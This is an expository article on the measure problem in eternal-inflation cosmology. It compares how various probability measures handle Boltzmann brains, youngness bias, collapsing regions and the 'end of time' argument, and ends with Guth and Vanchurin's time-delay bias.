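Vilenkin also kept the whole universe but used a measure with no clock. It multiplies how common each kind of pocket is by the number of observers who arise in a fixed volume of it, and late brains make the second factor infinite. He removed brains from the second factor and counted them alongside pockets in the first, since both appear at random in empty space. A lone brain then counts as one observer, while a pocket where life can evolve contains infinitely many, so the brains' share of observers is zero.

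Vilenkin recognised that this needs justifying, because galaxies also grew from quantum fluctuations. He distinguished fluctuations that occur at equilibrium from the events that follow a fluctuation, such as a big bang and the evolution of life. The distinction depends on how an observer came about, which a brain with our memories cannot check.

### Page's reply and the return of the young

Page answered Linde with an analogy in *Return of the Boltzmann Brains* (2006). He imagined people who think clearly for a hundred years and then spend trillions of years senile, with only occasional, mostly confused thoughts. Most of the thoughts in a whole lifetime are confused. But in a fast-growing population most people are young, so most thoughts at any moment are clear. Page compared Linde's method to counting the thoughts at one moment, and thought it simpler to count whole lives. For cosmology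 that means counting everyone who ever exists in one connected pocket, and Boltzmann brains then dominate again unless the pocket decays within about 20 billion years.

Page presented this method to show that two natural ways to count give opposite answers, without claiming that it was correct. He conceded that our ordered observations count against it, and that it does worse than Linde's method unless the universe is about to decay.

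The proper-time cutoff excludes late brains only because it gives so little weight to anything late, including us. Counting whole lives removes the factor e^(−λa) and the youngness bias with it, but then the cutoff no longer excludes the brains. The correction that counted each observation as if it happened at the bubble wall failed for the same reason.

Brains that form early also survive the cutoff. De Simone and colleagues cite a rate of exp(−10^40) for a 100 kg object at 300 K, around the highest temperature at which a human-like brain could work. Boltzmann babies start to outnumber us at a chance of exp(−10^61), which is far lower, so the cutoff replaces late brains with early ones.

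A rule can pass both tests, however. Linde considered a family of clocks that tick in units of H^(β−1), where β is 1 for proper time and 0 for scale-factor time. Brains are a problem only if β is smaller than about 10^(−10^50). With a β of 0.001 and an H₂ 10^60 times our own expansion rate, λ would be about 15 per cent above 3H. This would make brains negligible while increasing the youngness bias only slightly over that of scale-factor time. But nothing in physics singles out such a value, and the only reason to choose it would be to get the desired count.

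### An argument that undermines itself

Boltzmann dominance counts against a theory because it makes orderly experience improbable. De Simone and colleagues describe an ordinary observer who is about to look at the world again. If the theory is true, infinitely many brains share all her memories and thoughts at that moment, so she has no grounds for thinking that she isn't one of them. Nearly all of them will next experience something incoherent or nothing at all, and she should expect the same. Each orderly moment that follows is therefore evidence against the theory.

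Someone might reply that a brain would also remember an orderly past. Sean Carroll answers in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that belief in a theory on which we are probably such brains is "cognitively unstable". As *Realism about the external world* (2026) summarises the argument, if we are probably brains, our memories are probably false, including our knowledge of physics and the reasoning that led us to think we were brains. So nobody can rationally believe the theory on the evidence of physics.

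Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, accept that the usual argument that we are Boltzmann brains is circular. It starts from the laws of physics, which we know only from records of past experiments. If we were Boltzmann brains, those records would be unreliable, and we would have no reason to believe the laws. But they object that a circular argument can still have a true conclusion, so its failure removes one reason for thinking that we are brains without showing that we are not.

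Their own analysis treats the universe's entropy as a random process with the same rules forwards and backwards in time. To get a history from it, one must fix the entropy at some moment:

- If one fixes only the low entropy of the present, entropy probably rises in both directions from now, so our records are the result of a fluctuation.
- If one fixes only the very low entropy at the big bang, entropy rises from then on. This gives the second law of thermodynamics, and our records are reliable.
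- If one fixes only the entropy in the year 1000, events since then can be real while the history before that date is false.

Each of these choices fixes one moment, and physics alone does not determine which it should be. Wolpert and colleagues recommend using every value we have good reason to believe, including the entropy today and at the big bang. With suitable values, this rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. The approach assumes we can trust astronomical records, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts all records. They add that before astronomers had evidence for the big bang, scientists arguably should have concluded that they were Boltzmann brains.

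*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects the test. It argues that without some prior preference among hypotheses, we would have to think we were probably brains even in a universe that contained none. Observers with a universal prior like Solomonoff's would expect an orderly future even if they knew that brains were everywhere. If this is right, the number of brains is no reason to reject a cosmological model or any of the measures in the table. The youngness bias would still count against the measures that have it, because it conflicts with temperatures we have already measured.

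### Do the fluctuations happen?

All these counts assume that something happens in empty de Sitter space. In 2014, Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack argued that nothing does. A detector placed there would give random readings, but the vacuum contains no detector, and its quantum state does not change with time. The spread of possible results describes what a measurement would find, not a sequence of events in which particles sometimes form a brain. On this view, Γ is zero once space has settled into the vacuum state, and late brains disappear from every row of the table.

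*Breaking Eternal Inflation* uses the same reasoning to object to eternal inflation, and Boddy, Carroll and Pollack concluded that eternal inflation is less common than cosmologists suppose. Their argument therefore weakens the case for the multiverse as well as for Boltzmann brains. Both their argument and the objection fail if quantum states collapse spontaneously.

Space must also be able to settle down, which requires infinitely many independent quantum states so that disturbances can leave the region and never return. Dyson and colleagues' box has finitely many, so any state in it eventually recurs almost exactly. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) accepts such recurrences and calls Boltzmann brains the obvious obstacle. It proposes an eternal universe in which one kind of enormous fluctuation produces most intelligent observers, so that ordinary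 observers outnumber Boltzmann brains.

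## Replacement measures and what each repairs, 2005 to 2019

The proper-time cutoff keeps late Boltzmann brains out of the count only by giving almost no weight to anything late, including ordinary observers. A replacement has to remove this youngness bias without letting Boltzmann brains back into the count. Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, wrote that physicists had by then proposed dozens of measures, most of which gave different predictions.

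### Counting pockets

The youngness bias arises because a time cutoff catches most pocket universes early in their histories. One remedy is to count the pockets themselves and ignore when they formed. *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* sets out a procedure of this kind:

1. Scatter a large number of worldlines, the paths of freely falling particles, at random over an inflating region.
2. Follow each worldline until it enters a pocket, and tag that pocket.
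3. Discard any later worldline that enters a pocket with a tag.
4. Work out what share of the tagged pockets belongs to each type, and let the number of worldlines go to infinity.

Suppose that in each interval an inflating patch has a chance q_A of becoming a type A pocket and q_B of becoming a type B pocket. The share of type A is then q_A/(q_A + q_B), so a type that forms three times as often as the other gets three quarters of the total. The order in which the worldlines arrive does not affect the shares, so no global time is needed to calculate them. The youngness bias returns only if one also labels each pocket with the step at which a worldline first reached it.

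To turn a share of pockets into a share of observers, Vilenkin multiplied it by the number of observers who arise in a fixed starting volume of each pocket. Besides the trouble with late brains, this step causes another problem. If inflation inside a pocket lasts for N e-folds (expansions by a factor of e), the starting volume grows by a factor of e^{3N}, and so does the number of observers. In many models N is linked to Q, the strength of the early density ripples that grew into galaxies. Favoring long inflation so strongly then pushes the predicted Q to the edge of the range in which observers can exist, while the value we measure lies well inside it.

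Physicists call this the Q-catastrophe, and De Simone and colleagues add that the same runaway affects the strength of gravity. *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains* (Olum, Upadhyay and Vilenkin, 2021) lists pocket counting among the measures that conflict with observation, although Vilenkin had earlier defended it.

### Counting what one worldline can reach

The causal patch is a close relative of Bousso and Freivogel's causal diamond. It keeps everything that could send a signal to some point on one observer's worldline. Bousso and Yang (2009), in *Global-Local Duality in Eternal Inflation*, describe the procedure for the patch. One picks a starting vacuum, follows a worldline from there for as long as it lasts, and counts the events of each kind inside its patch. Vacuum decays happen at random, so one repeats this many times and compares the averages:

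$$\frac{p_I}{p_J}=\frac{\langle N_I\rangle}{\langle N_J\rangle}$$

Distant regions that inflate faster cannot overwhelm this count with new pockets, so the extreme youngness bias disappears. Ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains if each vacuum decays before it is likely to produce a Boltzmann brain.

The weak point is the choice of starting vacuum. Garriga and Vilenkin (2012) explain in *Watchers of the multiverse* that a typical worldline passes through a few vacua and then enters a terminal one, which it never leaves. Some terminal vacua have negative energy and collapse in a big crunch, while others have zero energy and last forever. In both cases the worldline visits only finitely many pockets, and a different worldline would visit different ones. The measure therefore requires averaging over a collection of starting points, and Garriga and Vilenkin regard it as essentially undefined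 until that collection is specified. De Simone and colleagues also find the dependence unattractive, because eternal inflation itself becomes independent of how it began.

### Measuring time by expansion

The scale-factor cutoff keeps the whole universe but changes the measure of time to one based on expansion. De Simone and colleagues illustrate it with a dust of test particles, spread evenly through a starting region and carried apart by the expansion. They count every event that happens before the local dust density drops below a chosen value, take ratios of the counts, and then lower the chosen density towards zero. If lengths have grown by a factor a, the density falls as 1/a³ and the scale-factor time is ln a.

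Every region grows by the same factor in one unit of scale-factor time, however fast it inflates in proper time. Later observers have more space, but newer pockets are more numerous, and the two effects cancel. Objects that form at a given density per unit of physical volume therefore carry the same weight whether they form early or late. The only remaining youngness bias is mild, at about 20 per cent per billion years.

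Galaxies complicate the definition. Dust inside a galaxy stops thinning out, so the clock there almost stops, and a galaxy that forms before the cutoff is counted for its whole lifetime. De Simone and colleagues considered several ways round this. One averages the expansion over larger regions, another removes everything in the future light cone of any point on the cutoff, and a third replaces the dust with massless particles, whose paths galaxies barely disturb. None looked clearly better, but the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers was essentially the same in all of them.

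### The family of clocks between and beyond

Proper time and scale-factor time belong to the family of clocks that Linde used in his calculation for late Boltzmann brains. If dt is a short interval on an ordinary watch and H is the local expansion rate, each clock in the family advances by

$$d\tau = H^{1-\beta}\,dt$$

Over a time interval dτ, a volume grows by a factor of e^{3H^β dτ}, where H is the Hubble rate. At β = 1 (proper time), fast-inflating regions grow most per unit of τ, while at β = 0 (scale factor time), all regions grow at the same rate. Linde and Noorbala worked out how the choice of β affects the predicted length of inflation.

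In their model, a false vacuum that expands at rate H₀ decays with equal probability into two kinds of region. Both then inflate at a slower rate H_s before heating up and forming galaxies, one kind for N₊ e-folds and the other for N₋. They are otherwise identical. At late times the ratio of their volumes at the time of galaxy formation is

$$\frac{V_+}{V_-}=e^{(3-w)(N_+-N_-)},\qquad w=3\left(\frac{H_0}{H_s}\right)^{\beta}-\frac{2\kappa}{H_s^{\beta}}$$

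where κ is the rate of decay into each kind. The 3 is the reward for extra inflation, since each additional e-fold multiplies volume by e³. The term w is the cost of waiting. Each additional e-fold takes 1/H_s^β units of time, and during that time the false vacuum goes on growing and producing rivals.

Suppose that H₀ is twice H_s and that one kind of region inflates for ten e-folds longer than the other. If κ is small enough to ignore, the formula gives:

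| β | Volume with longer inflation, relative to shorter |
|---|---|
| 1 (proper time) | about 10^−13 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10^−6 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 |
| 0 (scale factor) | 1 |
| −0.5 | 6,500 |
| −1 | 3 million |

A positive β gives more weight to regions that finish inflating sooner and, for the same reason, to early observers within a pocket. A negative β reverses this weighting, because H^β is then largest where H is smallest. Cold, nearly empty space grows fastest by this clock, so typical observers live in it. Linde and Noorbala call this the "oldness" problem and treat it as equivalent to Boltzmann dominance.

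They conclude that β must be zero "with an incredible precision". They write that an optimist might take this as a sign that the scale-factor clock is special, while a pessimist would see predictions that depend absurdly on an arbitrary choice.

A small negative β is more dangerous than a small positive one, however. In the example above, a β of 0.001 changes the ratio by only 2 per cent, which agrees with Linde's earlier finding that a small positive value can pass both tests. If β is negative, a cold vacuum that can hold brains gains at every tick on the regions that supply new pockets, and only the vacuum's own decay can offset the gain. That decay may be so slow that even a β of −10^−100 would be too negative.

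The largest positive β that is harmless also depends on the prediction. *Self-Organised Localisation* uses the same family for a field that can vary over an enormous range. In that case, the extra weight on high-energy regions dominates unless β is zero or extremely close to it.

### When ordinary observers dominate

At β = 0 the contest between brains and ordinary observers depends on how vacua decay. De Simone and colleagues worked this out for a universe with many kinds of vacuum. Let f_i be the fraction of the dust in vacuum i at scale-factor time t. Vacuum i loses dust at its total decay rate κ_i and gains it when other vacua j turn into i, at rates κ_ij:

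$$\frac{df_i}{dt}=-\kappa_i f_i+\sum_j \kappa_{ij} f_j$$

Some dust is always falling into terminal vacua. At late times the fractions in all the other vacua therefore shrink at one very slow rate q, and their proportions s_i stay fixed. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$(\kappa_i-q)\,s_i=\sum_j \kappa_{ij}s_j$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which new regions of vacuum i appear. Ordinary observers arise only in the aftermath of a big bang, so their number is proportional to this side. Brains can appear for as long as the vacuum lasts, so their number is proportional to s_i times κ_i^BB, the rate at which brains form per horizon volume per expansion time. For a vacuum that decays much faster than q, the ratio is

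$$\frac{N_{\text{brains}}}{N_{\text{ordinary}}}\approx\frac{\kappa_i^{BB}}{\kappa_i}$$

The calculation ignores any factor between exp(−10^14) and exp(10^14), since even the fastest estimate of brain formation has an exponent of −10^16. So it makes no difference if the chance that life evolves in a region the size of our observable universe is 10^−1000, or if string theory has perhaps 10^500 vacua. But if even one vacuum produces brains too quickly, those brains could outweigh the ordinary observers in all the others.

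A short chain of vacua shows where new pockets come from. Suppose a false vacuum F decays into a habitable vacuum I, I decays into a terminal vacuum, and nothing ever jumps back up in energy. If I decays more slowly than F, old regions of I soon outnumber new ones, and the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers grows without limit. Now add a vacuum D that lasts longer than either and very rarely jumps up to F. D comes to fill almost all of space and keeps replenishing F, so I only has to decay faster than it forms brains to keep them from dominating.

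De Simone and colleagues then generalised the example. They assumed that one longest-lived vacuum D feeds every other relevant vacuum through a single rare upward jump, followed by decays that are not unusually rare. Ordinary observers then dominate if and only if

$$\frac{\kappa_j^{BB}}{\kappa_j}\ll 1 \;\text{ for every vacuum } j \text{ except } D, \qquad \frac{\kappa_D^{BB}}{\kappa_{\text{up}}}\ll 1$$

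where κ_up is the rate of upward jumps out of D. These jumps are so rare that the second condition probably requires D to produce no brains at all. That is plausible, because the longest-lived vacuum is likely to have physics too simple for complex structures. Without the assumption about D, De Simone and colleagues derived similar conditions that guarantee a majority of ordinary observers but may be stricter than necessary.

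It is unclear whether real vacua meet the first condition. For one class of string-theory models, calculations gave decay rates of at least exp(−10^22). Brains built like ours form far more slowly than that. But the highest estimated formation rate for a computer made of massless gas is slightly above this minimum, and the highest for a computer at the physical limit of information storage is well above it. De Simone and colleagues concluded that brains did not rule out the scale-factor cutoff but that the situation was uncertain. Linde and Noorbala were more worried by the number of vacua, because if each unexplored vacuum has an even chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all of them do is exponentially small.

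Olum and colleagues found a general reason why the condition might hold. Random fluctuations in empty space produce black holes as well as brains, and a black hole absorbs some of the dust that defines the measure. That dust never reaches the cutoff, so the vacuum loses volume as if it had decayed. Lighter objects form more often, and the lightest black hole has roughly the Planck mass, 2 × 10^−5 gram. If every brain is heavier than this, black holes remove volume faster than brains appear in it, and ordinary observers outnumber brains in every vacuum other than D.

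In our universe the effect would become noticeable only after space had expanded by a factor of about exp(exp(10^60)). This delay does not affect the measure, because the measure takes the cutoff to infinity. The assumption about mass holds for human brains and for every computer yet built, but a computer limited only by the number of bits it must store could be lighter. Physicists also disagree about how to calculate the rate at which small black holes form. Because a stable vacuum of zero energy never decays, the scale-factor cutoff would fail if brains could form there at any nonzero rate. De Simone and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that the thermal rate falls to zero as the vacuum energy does.

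### Measures that turn out to agree

The causal patch measure counts within one observer's patch, while a time cutoff counts across a whole universe up to a late time. Bousso and Yang proved that the causal patch gives exactly the same probabilities as one particular time cutoff, provided the patches start in the right vacuum.

The clock for this cutoff is called light-cone time. Take an event Q and ask what fraction of the worldlines from the starting surface ever enter Q's future, the region that a signal from Q could reach. Call this fraction ε(Q). An early event can affect many worldlines, while a late one can affect few, because expansion has carried them out of reach. The light-cone time of Q is

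$$t(Q)=-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln \epsilon(Q)$$

A worldline's patch contains Q exactly when that worldline enters Q's future. So a randomly chosen patch contains Q with probability ε(Q) = e^{−3t}. The patch measure therefore counts the same events as the cutoff but weights each by e^{−3t}.

At late times the number of events of type I before time t grows as c_I e^{γt}, with the same γ for every type. Under the cutoff, the relative probability of types I and J is c_I/c_J. Under the patch measure, the total for type I is

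$$c_I\,\gamma\int e^{(\gamma-3)t}\,dt$$

The integral is the same for every type, so it cancels and the ratio is again c_I/c_J.

The cancellation requires that all types of event are already growing together when the patches begin, which in practice means starting nearly every patch in the longest-lived vacuum. According to *New Local Duals in Eternal Inflation* (2012), a local measure reproduces a global one only if it takes its starting conditions from the global measure's late-time behaviour. For someone who already accepts the light-cone cutoff, this supplies the starting conditions that the patch measure lacks. Someone who prefers another theory of how the universe began can start the patches elsewhere and get different answers. *The Multiverse Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2011) concludes that, with the matching start, the view from one causal diamond and a cutoff on the whole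 multiverse give the same predictions.

The scale-factor cutoff also has a local counterpart. *Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008) surrounds a single worldline with a tube of fixed physical width, called a "fat geodesic", and counts the events inside. Every region expands by the same factor between two values of scale-factor time, so a set of these tubes contains a fair sample of the universe. The equivalence between the two measures also requires the worldline to start in the longest-lived vacuum, and it fails wherever matter has collapsed, as in galaxies.

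By 2011 Freivogel had reduced the proposals he judged compatible with observation to two pairs: light-cone time with the causal diamond, and scale-factor time with the fat geodesic. Nobody had found a natural local partner for proper time. Bousso and Yang acknowledged that two measures can agree and both be wrong. They preferred the light-cone pair because the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region by the area of its boundary, gives some independent support to both members. They knew of no principle that favoured the other pair.

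Both pairs have the same problem with the longest-lived vacuum, which can reach most other vacua only by first jumping up in energy. Larger jumps are exponentially rarer, so a few vacua close to it in energy might receive nearly all the probability, leaving too little variety to explain why our vacuum energy is so small. Bousso and Yang noted that this problem disappears for some reasonable values of the model's parameters. Olum and colleagues propose another solution, in which small regions jump straight to the highest available energy and then descend in many different ways. No established calculation gives the rate of such jumps, and Olum and colleagues describe their formula for it as a plausible guess.

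### Regions that collapse

The cosmological constant Λ is positive in our universe. A pocket with negative Λ expands and then collapses. Several measures that handle expansion well give such pockets too much weight.

The causal patch measure predicts a tiny negative Λ, contrary to observation, because of how long pockets with negative Λ last. In Linde and Noorbala's formula, the lifetime of a collapsing universe is proportional to 1/√|Λ|, so a value closer to zero gives observers more time and lets a worldline receive signals from more of them. Garriga and Vilenkin report that the probability becomes infinite as Λ approaches zero, most strongly from the negative side.

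Light-cone time is equivalent to the causal patch, so it should fail in the same way, and Vilenkin and Yamada (2019) say in *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* that it does. Olum and colleagues reject the causal patch for this failure, yet list light-cone time among the measures that observation has not excluded. These two verdicts are hard to reconcile unless light-cone time needs a different rule in collapsing regions. Bousso and Yang had suggested that it might, because the reasoning behind light-cone time is strongest where Λ is positive.

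The scale-factor cutoff runs into difficulty when space contracts, because its clock then runs backwards. The usual remedy includes the whole contracting phase of any region that begins to contract before the cutoff, which adds weight to negative Λ. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* found no conflict with observation. *Geometric origin of coincidences and hierarchies in the landscape* (2010) reached a less favourable result for the fat geodesic. It attributes the disagreement partly to different rules for collapsing regions and partly to the earlier paper's assumption that matter is spread evenly. It leaves open whether any precise definition would recover the earlier answer.

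Vilenkin and Yamada designed a clock that cannot run backwards. Attach a tiny piece of space to each worldline and let V(τ) be its volume, relative to the start, after a proper time τ. The new time is the total four-dimensional volume that the piece has swept out:

$$\Omega(\tau)=\int_0^{\tau} V(\tau')\,d\tau'$$

Volume is never negative, so Ω increases even while space contracts. In a region that expands steadily at rate H, Ω is close to a³/3H, so the cutoff nearly matches a scale-factor cutoff. Faster-expanding vacua get an extra factor of H, but this is negligible beside the exponential factors that determine whether Boltzmann brains dominate. The conditions for ordinary observers to dominate are therefore very similar under the two cutoffs, and the youngness bias should be just as mild.

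Vilenkin and Yamada compared the two cutoffs by calculating the probability of each value of Λ among pockets otherwise like ours. They assumed that the number of observers is proportional to the number of large galaxies and that observers take five billion years to evolve. The probability of a positive Λ was 8 per cent under the 4-volume cutoff and 3 per cent under the scale-factor cutoff. Since the observed Λ is positive, these results count somewhat against both measures without refuting either. Vilenkin and Yamada expect the true figures to be higher, because regions with negative Λ contract, and galaxies there merge more often and expose their planets to passing stars and nearby supernovae.

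The new clock has defects too. A surface of constant Ω is not always spacelike, so the cutoff can include an event but exclude part of its past. Vilenkin and Yamada would fix this by removing the future light cones of all points on the cutoff surface. The definition is also not unique, because replacing V with any positive power of V gives another clock that never runs backwards. They prefer the first power for its clear geometric meaning, but hope that a fundamental theory will eventually settle the choice.

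### Restarting the clocks

Linde's stationary measure starts a separate clock for each process when its steady growth begins. In the two-branch model, this removes the cost of waiting from the formula, and only the reward for extra inflation remains:

$$\frac{V_+}{V_-}=e^{3(N_+-N_-)}$$

Linde and Noorbala tested the measures on a version of the model in which inflation is not eternal. The universe is then finite, so one can count every galaxy it ever contains. The branch with ten more e-folds has e^30 (about 10 trillion) times as many galaxies. When inflation becomes eternal, the proper-time cutoff switches to favouring the shorter branch, and the scale-factor cutoff gives the two branches equal weight. The causal diamond agrees with the direct count only if inflation is short enough for one observer to see the whole universe. Only the stationary measure gives the same answer whether or not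 inflation is eternal.

Linde and Noorbala did not think that the sudden change refuted the other measures, which their inventors had designed for eternal inflation. The stationary measure is continuous, but it favors long inflation by a factor of e^{3N}, which brings back the Q-catastrophe, although physicists have suggested several ways to avoid it. De Simone and colleagues accept that the measure can avoid both the youngness bias and Boltzmann dominance, although Bousso and colleagues' objection about uneven temperatures remains in dispute.

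### A worldline that never ends

Garriga and Vilenkin's watcher measure, like the causal patch, follows a single worldline, but they assume that the worldline of their imaginary observer, the watcher, continues past a big crunch. They conjecture that a full theory of gravity will replace the crunch with a bounce, after which the region expands again, often in a different vacuum. If there are finitely many vacua and each can eventually lead to any other, a typical worldline visits each one infinitely often.

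The measure compares events A and B by counting how often the watcher's worldline passes through each and taking the limit of the ratio as the worldline continues forever. The worldline is more likely to cross a large or long experiment than a small or short one, so the measure divides each count by the event's cross-section, the size of the target it presents to the worldline. Any clock that increases along the worldline gives the same limit. Almost every starting point does too, so the measure requires no theory of how the universe began.

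The problems of youth and long inflation reappear if an event is defined as a long history, such as one that runs from the start of inflation in a pocket to an experiment billions of years later. The watcher is most likely to meet such a history near its beginning, before expansion carries the future laboratory sites away. One early region can lead to e^{3N} times as many experiments after N e-folds, so the Q-catastrophe returns. To avoid it, Garriga and Vilenkin count only the final experiment and any records it contains. They concede that some youngness bias remains for events that last about as long as the universe takes to expand appreciably.

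The expected number of Boltzmann brains in each visit to a vacuum is the rate at which they form multiplied by the time the watcher spends there. Garriga and Vilenkin think bounces could also greatly reduce Boltzmann dominance, because a crunch reaches enormous energy and can send the watcher straight into a new round of inflation, without the long wait for a fluctuation that Dyson and colleagues' sealed box requires. But if the watcher's worldline ends at a crunch, it is finite, and the measure is no better defined than the causal patch. Vilenkin and Yamada, and later Olum and colleagues, chose not to assume that bounces occur.

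| Measure | Youngness bias | When brains stay in the minority | What it must assume | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket counting | None, unless one adds a time order | If one counts them separately from life in pockets | A rule for observers per pocket | Extreme density ripples |
| Causal patch or diamond | Mild | Each vacuum decays faster than it forms brains | A starting vacuum | Prefers a tiny negative Λ |
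| Scale-factor cutoff | Mild | De Simone and colleagues' conditions hold | A rule for collapsing regions | Clock runs backwards in contraction |
| Light-cone time cutoff | Mild | As for the causal patch | A special rule may be needed where Λ ≤ 0 | Prefers negative Λ |
| Stationary measure | Removed, though critics dispute this | Usually, by Linde's analysis | A starting time for each process | Extreme density ripples |
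| Watcher measure | Some, for long events | Brains are rare in each visit | Crunches lead to bounces | The bounce is a conjecture |
| 4-volume cutoff | Mild | Nearly the same as for the scale-factor cutoff | A repair where its surfaces are not spacelike | Gives positive Λ only an 8 per cent chance |

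## Limits on every time cutoff, 2010 to 2012

Under the scale-factor and light-cone cutoffs, the youngness bias is too weak to conflict with any observation. The bias arises because some people's lives cross the cutoff, so the count includes their early years and leaves out the rest. Between 2010 and 2012, physicists disagreed about what this means for those people. The problem affects every measure that counts only what lies inside a finite region of spacetime, even if its predictions fit the data.

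### Does time end at the cutoff?

Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, imagined observers whose lives start just before their watches show one o'clock and finish just after two. Each would normally see both hours, but for some the cutoff falls between them. If N₁ sightings of one o'clock and N₂ of two o'clock occur before the cutoff, a fraction 1 − N₂/N₁ of the observers who see one o'clock never reach two. A measure treats such fractions as probabilities, so Bousso and colleagues concluded that each observer has a real chance of running into the cutoff, where time ends for that observer.

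Moving the cutoff later doesn't change the fraction of lives it leaves incomplete. As with the youngness bias, the ratio N₂/N₁ doesn't depend on the cutoff time. It is e^{−λΔt}, where Δt is the hour between the two sightings in global time.

The danger to us depends on the measure:

| Cutoff | Even chance that time ends within | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patch or light-cone time | 3.7 billion years | 5.3 billion years |
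| Fat geodesic or scale-factor time | 3.3 billion years | 5 billion years |
| Proper time | a tiny fraction of a second | a tiny fraction of a second |

The fat geodesic shows where such figures come from, because expansion carries observers out of its tube. Space will double in volume over the next 3.3 billion years, and by then half of the observers will have left. At the present rate of expansion, an observer's chance of leaving during an eighty-year life is about one in 60 million.

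Under the causal patch and light-cone cutoffs, nobody could see time end for someone else, because the light from that event would reach only places beyond the cutoff. But we can observe that time has not ended yet, and this refutes the proper-time cutoff, under which time would almost certainly end within the next second.

For the causal patch, Bousso and colleagues suggested a less strange interpretation. To someone who stays outside a black hole, an object that falls in appears to heat up and merge with the horizon. The edge of the causal patch is also a horizon, so a person who reached it might heat up and merge with it in the same way. More radically, they proposed that this person might actually experience the heat.

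### Objections to the end of time

One way to avoid the conclusion is to consider only observers who reach two o'clock. Bousso and colleagues compared this to forecasting tomorrow's weather on the assumption that it won't rain, which makes sense as a forecast but doesn't prevent rain.

Another objection is that any particular observer's whole life falls before the cutoff once the cutoff is late enough. They answered that we don't know which observer we are, and that we would not need a measure if we did.

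The most serious objection is that the incomplete lives are an artefact of the cutoff. A survey of all the clocks made on Earth so far would include new ones that have struck one but not yet two, and nobody would conclude that those clocks are doomed. Bousso and colleagues replied with two imaginary civilisations, both growing exponentially. In one, births eventually stop and everyone lives out a full life. In the other, a comet kills everybody at once. A survey taken before either end finds the same proportion of incomplete lives in both, although people die early only in the second. Telling the two apart requires looking at the complete population. An eternally inflating universe has no complete population with definite proportions, which is why cosmologists introduced a cutoff. On this view, the cutoff defines the population, so there is nothing beyond it that could show the incomplete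 lives to be an artefact.

One could also bend the cutoff around observers so that it never falls partway through an observer's life. Such a rule would have to refer to matter as well as geometry, and Bousso and colleagues knew of no well-defined version.

They also pointed out that the causal patch's most successful prediction depends on these observers being missing. If Λ is positive, the patch favours values at which vacuum energy starts to dominate at about the time observers live, as it does in our universe. This works because expansion pushes later generations out of the patch, so they count for less.

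Bousso and colleagues claimed only that the end of time follows from three assumptions: inflation is eternal, a geometric cutoff defines probabilities, and those probabilities are the relative frequencies of events inside the cutoff. Anyone certain that time cannot end must reject at least one of these assumptions.

### The coin and the alarm clocks

Guth and Vanchurin sharpened the difficulty with a thought experiment. Someone tosses a fair coin and sets a sleeper's alarm without revealing the result. The alarm rings after a short time s if the coin lands heads, and after a long time l if it lands tails. The sleeper wakes not knowing how much time has passed. How likely is it that the sleep was short?

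The coin suggests 1/2. But a cutoff includes only the wakings that happen before it, so the factor e^{−λa} that reduces the count of older observers applies here too, with the length of the sleep as a:

$$\frac{N_{\text{short}}}{N_{\text{long}}}=\frac{e^{-\lambda s}}{e^{-\lambda l}}=e^{\lambda(l-s)}=Z,\qquad P(\text{short})=\frac{Z}{Z+1}$$

Z is the factor by which the number of experiments grows between the two alarms. Suppose one pair of sleepers starts at hour 0, two pairs at hour 1, four at hour 2 and so on. In each pair, one person sleeps for a minute and the other for an hour and a minute. Shortly after the alarms at hour 10, 2,047 short sleepers and 1,023 long sleepers have woken. An hour later, the totals are 4,095 and 2,047. Every long sleeper eventually wakes, but at any late time about two thirds of the people who have woken were short sleepers.

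For sleeps of a minute and an hour in our universe, the scale-factor cutoff raises the probability of the short sleep above 1/2 by only about 6 × 10^−15. That probability would reach 2/3 if the two alarms were 3.3 billion years apart. The proper-time cutoff makes the short sleep practically certain even when the alarms are a second apart.

Now suppose the sleeper goes back to sleep without learning the result, and a final alarm rings just over an hour after the toss in every case. The cutoff includes equal numbers of these final wakings for each result, so the probability falls back to 1/2. The sleeper seems to have learned nothing that would explain the rise or the fall.

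The puzzle disappears if time can end, because waking up is then evidence. The chance of surviving a sleep of length a is e^{−λa}, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{short}\mid\text{awake})=\frac{\tfrac12 e^{-\lambda s}}{\tfrac12 e^{-\lambda s}+\tfrac12 e^{-\lambda l}}=\frac{Z}{Z+1}$$

The result is the same, but some long sleepers now never wake. The final alarm restores even odds because everyone who hears it has survived equally long. Bousso and colleagues argued that anyone who insists every sleeper wakes cannot explain why the odds change.

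### Guth and Vanchurin's answer

Guth and Vanchurin accepted the odds but denied that time has to end. In their model, the laws of physics generate an infinite universe step by step, as adding one repeatedly generates the whole numbers. They apply the cutoff afterwards, to take a limit. Half of the whole numbers up to any N exceed N when doubled, however large N is, yet every whole number can be doubled. Similarly, a woman who is 39 when her life crosses the cutoff counts as a 39-year-old at that stage of the calculation, but the cutoff does not change her chance of reaching 90.

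Guth and Vanchurin explained the sleeper's odds with a version of the experiment that has no sleepers but keeps the two alarm times. Each experiment sends a "heads" report to an archive after a minute and a "tails" report after an hour. Because the number of experiments is growing, the archive receives heads reports at Z times the rate of tails reports, even though people write them in pairs. If the reports are numbered in the order they are written, heads reports are odd and tails reports are even. In the order they arrive, the list might begin 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, which is the rearrangement that makes two thirds of the whole numbers odd without leaving any out. Bousso and colleagues had argued that the people who fall asleep and the people who wake can have different proportions of heads and tails only if some never wake. Guth and Vanchurin replied that this is true of finite groups but not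 of infinite ones.

They called the effect time-delay bias. If the delay before a report depends on the result, the result with the shorter delay turns up more often. (Some AI designs may favour fast answers for a related reason.) On this view, the sleeper's odds depend on when one counts, and the sleeper could have calculated them before going to bed.

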